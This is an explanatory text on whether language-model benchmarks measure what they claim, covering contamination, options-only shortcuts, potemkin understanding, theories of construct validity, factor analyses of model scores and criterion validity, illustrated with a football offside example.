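Outsiders rarely know how many of a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues recommend testing for contamination when a benchmark is created, keeping some questions private, and adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Another check is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's, and they consider contamination the likely cause. That inference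 holds only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

Even on an uncontaminated test, a model may work out an answer from the options alone. The four options in the Red 9 question still mention offside when the description of the attack is covered up, and anyone who knows that offside leads to an indirect free kick can rule out the direct free kick. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports tests in which language models saw a few examples and then the options without the question. In 11 of 12 cases, they did significantly better than always picking the most common answer would. Larger models tended to do better, so the problem may grow as models improve.

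A tester can replace the chance level in the earlier correction for guessing with the options-only score. With four options, correcting for chance reduces a score of 90% to 87%. If the model gets 50% from the options alone, the same score corrects to (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%. This may be too harsh, because the model may be able to answer most of those 50% properly anyway.

A better safeguard is to use paired questions, such as Red 9's attack and the version in which the throw goes straight to Red 9. Both can use the same four options, so a model that ignores the description will tend to give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

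*None of the Others* (2025) proposes another test to distinguish reasoning from memorisation: replacing the correct option with "none of the others". A model can then no longer choose the original answer because it is familiar. Wang and colleagues found large drops in performance when they made the same kind of replacement with "none of the above". Chain of thought reduced the drop for some models on their mathematics questions, but Llama 3.1 still did much worse without the original answer.

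A drop of this kind isn't proof of memorisation, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. A fan who has never seen the test but half remembers 1925 might pick it from a list, then settle for 1907 when it is missing. The drop is more informative for a scenario question. Someone who has worked out that Red 9 is offside and that Blue gets an indirect free kick can confidently reject the other three options, so a large drop suggests that the model was choosing among the options without first working out the decision.

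### Potemkin understanding

Even if the questions are sound and the model has used no shortcut, its success may be weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to notice.

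They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone set. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept label every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A set *S* is a keystone set if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might hold,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

Suppose people misunderstood offside in only three ways: they judged the position when the player receives the ball, they treated an offside position as an offence in itself, or they forgot the exception for throw-ins. Three attacks in which play should continue, one for each mistake, would be enough to detect them. A person who always let play continue would also get these three right, so the set also needs an offence, such as Red 9's. Under this assumption, anyone who got all four right would understand the rule.

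A model might pass the same four cases and then fail where no fan would, for instance whenever the attacking team plays from right to left. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with fake fronts that Potemkin supposedly built. If models can have it, a keystone set for people is not a valid test for models.

To look for it, they used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts by classifying examples, generating new ones, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit. These are the approximate error rates for concepts that the model had defined correctly:

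| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues published a rate of 0.55 for classifying, twice the figure in the table, because they scaled it so that guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a rate of 1. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised the error. All seven models are now old, so the paper's argument matters more than the rates.

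One objection is that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, since a student can memorize one. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a real keystone set might need more questions, so they also simulated sets that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. The models' later performance improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time would meet this standard for only about 60% of concepts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

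People might also fail the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Human scores on the same questions would be a stronger reply, especially for the psychology examples. Those examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which biases a post shows.

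A more basic problem is that the formal definition of understanding treats any wrong answer as a failure to understand. It gives each person a single fixed interpretation, so it can't account for slips, such as a wrong call by a referee who understands offside. A potemkin does show that correctly defining a concept can't prove that a model understands it, but a correct definition may still make understanding more likely.

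Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves, which can be done without a human grader. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, they had it write and answer five related questions, then grade the answers in separate conversations. They also had it produce slightly wrong answers and grade those. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but rejected this answer when grading it.

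Overall, about 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat their rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken, and errors go unnoticed when a model approves its own wrong answer. Their argument again assumes that every mistake is a misunderstanding.

In a simpler check, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in less than 2%. On the MMLU-based test, however, o3-mini did worse, with about 33% of its grades wrong compared with about 23% for GPT-4o, so the two tests can't both be measuring a single tendency to hold incoherent concepts.

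These problems weaken the claim that models generally lack the concepts they can define, but they mostly don't affect the point about exams. A few questions written to catch typical human mistakes may not catch a model's mistakes. A larger and more varied set of questions would help, including some that seem too easy to ask a person.

### Three accounts of validity

The disagreement about potemkins is partly about what it would take to measure understanding. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three answers from the philosophy of psychology.

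Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended a causal account in 2004, in which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. An offside test would be valid only if something inside models amounted to a grasp of offside and produced their answers. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for now. Researchers have linked internal parts of models to narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but not convincingly to reasoning.

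Under the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, researchers ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The four-step argument about offside is an example. This approach shows where to look for weaknesses, but Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in saying what an ability like reasoning is.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On this account, an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other abilities and with observable things. A network for offside might predict that two independently written offside tests rank models in much the same order, and that offside scores rise with scores on other rules but not with the ability to spell players' names. If the results match these predictions, the test is valid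 relative to that network.

For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities such as reasoning, with a general factor above them. A researcher would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the abilities correlate as the theory predicts.

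If they don't, either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is a reasonable starting point, but a researcher who always blames the benchmarks will never find out that a human theory doesn't fit models. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may eventually need revision, and defends it as a way to keep words like "reasoning" close to what readers take them to mean.

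Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, rejects applying the human theory unchanged to language models, because models can memorise test items in training and their size strongly predicts their scores. Neither has a close human parallel. Kearns also describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to fit human ability categories to the results of 591 models but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The results did fit a structure with one general factor and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

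Kearns instead derives abilities from the results. The basic method, factor analysis, explains a model's scores on many tasks by a smaller number of hidden factors:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of scores, *f* is the model's level on each factor, *L* contains the weight of each factor in each task, and *e* is error. Kearns applied this to 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and it was moderately related to the number of parameters (*R*² = 0.47, where 1 is a perfect fit). Kearns concludes that this factor mostly reflects model size rather than a general ability.

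Kearns' own version includes language model size as a variable and lets scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. Three factors then replace the large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first matters most for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for tracking shuffled objects over several steps.

The results don't clearly support Kearns's argument that including size shows the single factor to be an illusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors also still follow size, one of them more closely than the original did (*R*² = 0.55). The change in factors seems to come mostly from the curve, so the number of abilities a researcher finds can depend on a technical assumption about how scores rise.

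### Whether knowledge and reasoning scores come apart

For a graded benchmark, the most important prediction in such a network is that knowledge and reasoning are distinguishable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, as part of a study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If the labels refer to different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but in general they didn't.

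Results for individual questions agreed. Desai and colleagues predicted whether each model would answer a question correctly, using either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. Here is how much the separate abilities helped:

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
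|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Refusal benchmarks test whether models decline harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether they also decline harmless ones.

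This result means that a ranking of models is poor evidence that a benchmark's levels measure different things. Asking the same model about the same case with and without the rule avoids this problem. The result doesn't prove that recall and reasoning are the same ability. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. General ability could raise both scores, just as age increases both shoe size and vocabulary among pupils aged five to 18.

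Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format predicted its results better than its label did. They compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks that used multiple-choice questions, free answers graded by exact matching, or free answers graded by a model. In a joint analysis, sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a label (0.275 compared with 0.138). Most of the difference was between model-graded benchmarks and all the others, so a scenario level graded by a model could look like a separate ability simply because of the grader.

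Exemplars may matter here too. Desai and colleagues used none, while the HELM results they compared against came from few-shot prompts. On four benchmarks with free answers scored by exact match, the two projects' results correlated at only 0.25 on average, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Desai and colleagues suspect formatting problems and left the four out of their main analysis. This evidence is weak because only three models were in both projects.

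### Prediction without a claim about understanding

A football association that wants a model to answer referees' questions needs to know how often the answers will be right, but may not care whether the model understands offside. Many researchers have long judged other kinds of AI this way. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, nobody credits a program that finds disease in X-rays with an understanding of vision. They also accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source, whether or not it has potemkins.

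On this view, we should judge a score by whether it predicts a result that somebody needs. Psychologists call this criterion validity. Freiesleben gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms by its reasoning score, which makes sense only if that score correlates strongly with skill at the task. The association could have several models answer last season's questions from referees, ask officials to grade the answers, and see which benchmark level best predicts the grades. If the fact level did as well as the scenario level, the association could use the cheaper one and ignore its label.

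Prediction may not need well-defined abilities either. Kearns hid one BIG-Bench Hard task at a time, then used the other tasks and the results of weaker models to predict how the strongest fifth of models scored on it. On a transformed scale, the average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns' factors, 1.47 for an older method whose components are harder to interpret, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and the older method did better on the sports task.

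This approach does not assume that success means the same thing in a model as in a person, which is the most doubtful premise. It still needs representative questions, correct answer keys and protection against contamination, because a memorised answer won't help with a new question from a referee. It also needs evidence from real use, which is often missing. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

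The main weakness of treating a score as a prediction is that a good record on last season's questions predicts next season's results only if the questions and the laws stay much the same. If the IFAB rewrote the offside law, the association would want to know whether the model could apply the new text or would keep giving the old decisions. Many people would call the ability to apply the new text understanding. Someone who avoids that word can treat this ability as something else to predict, and test it with altered rules before the law changes.
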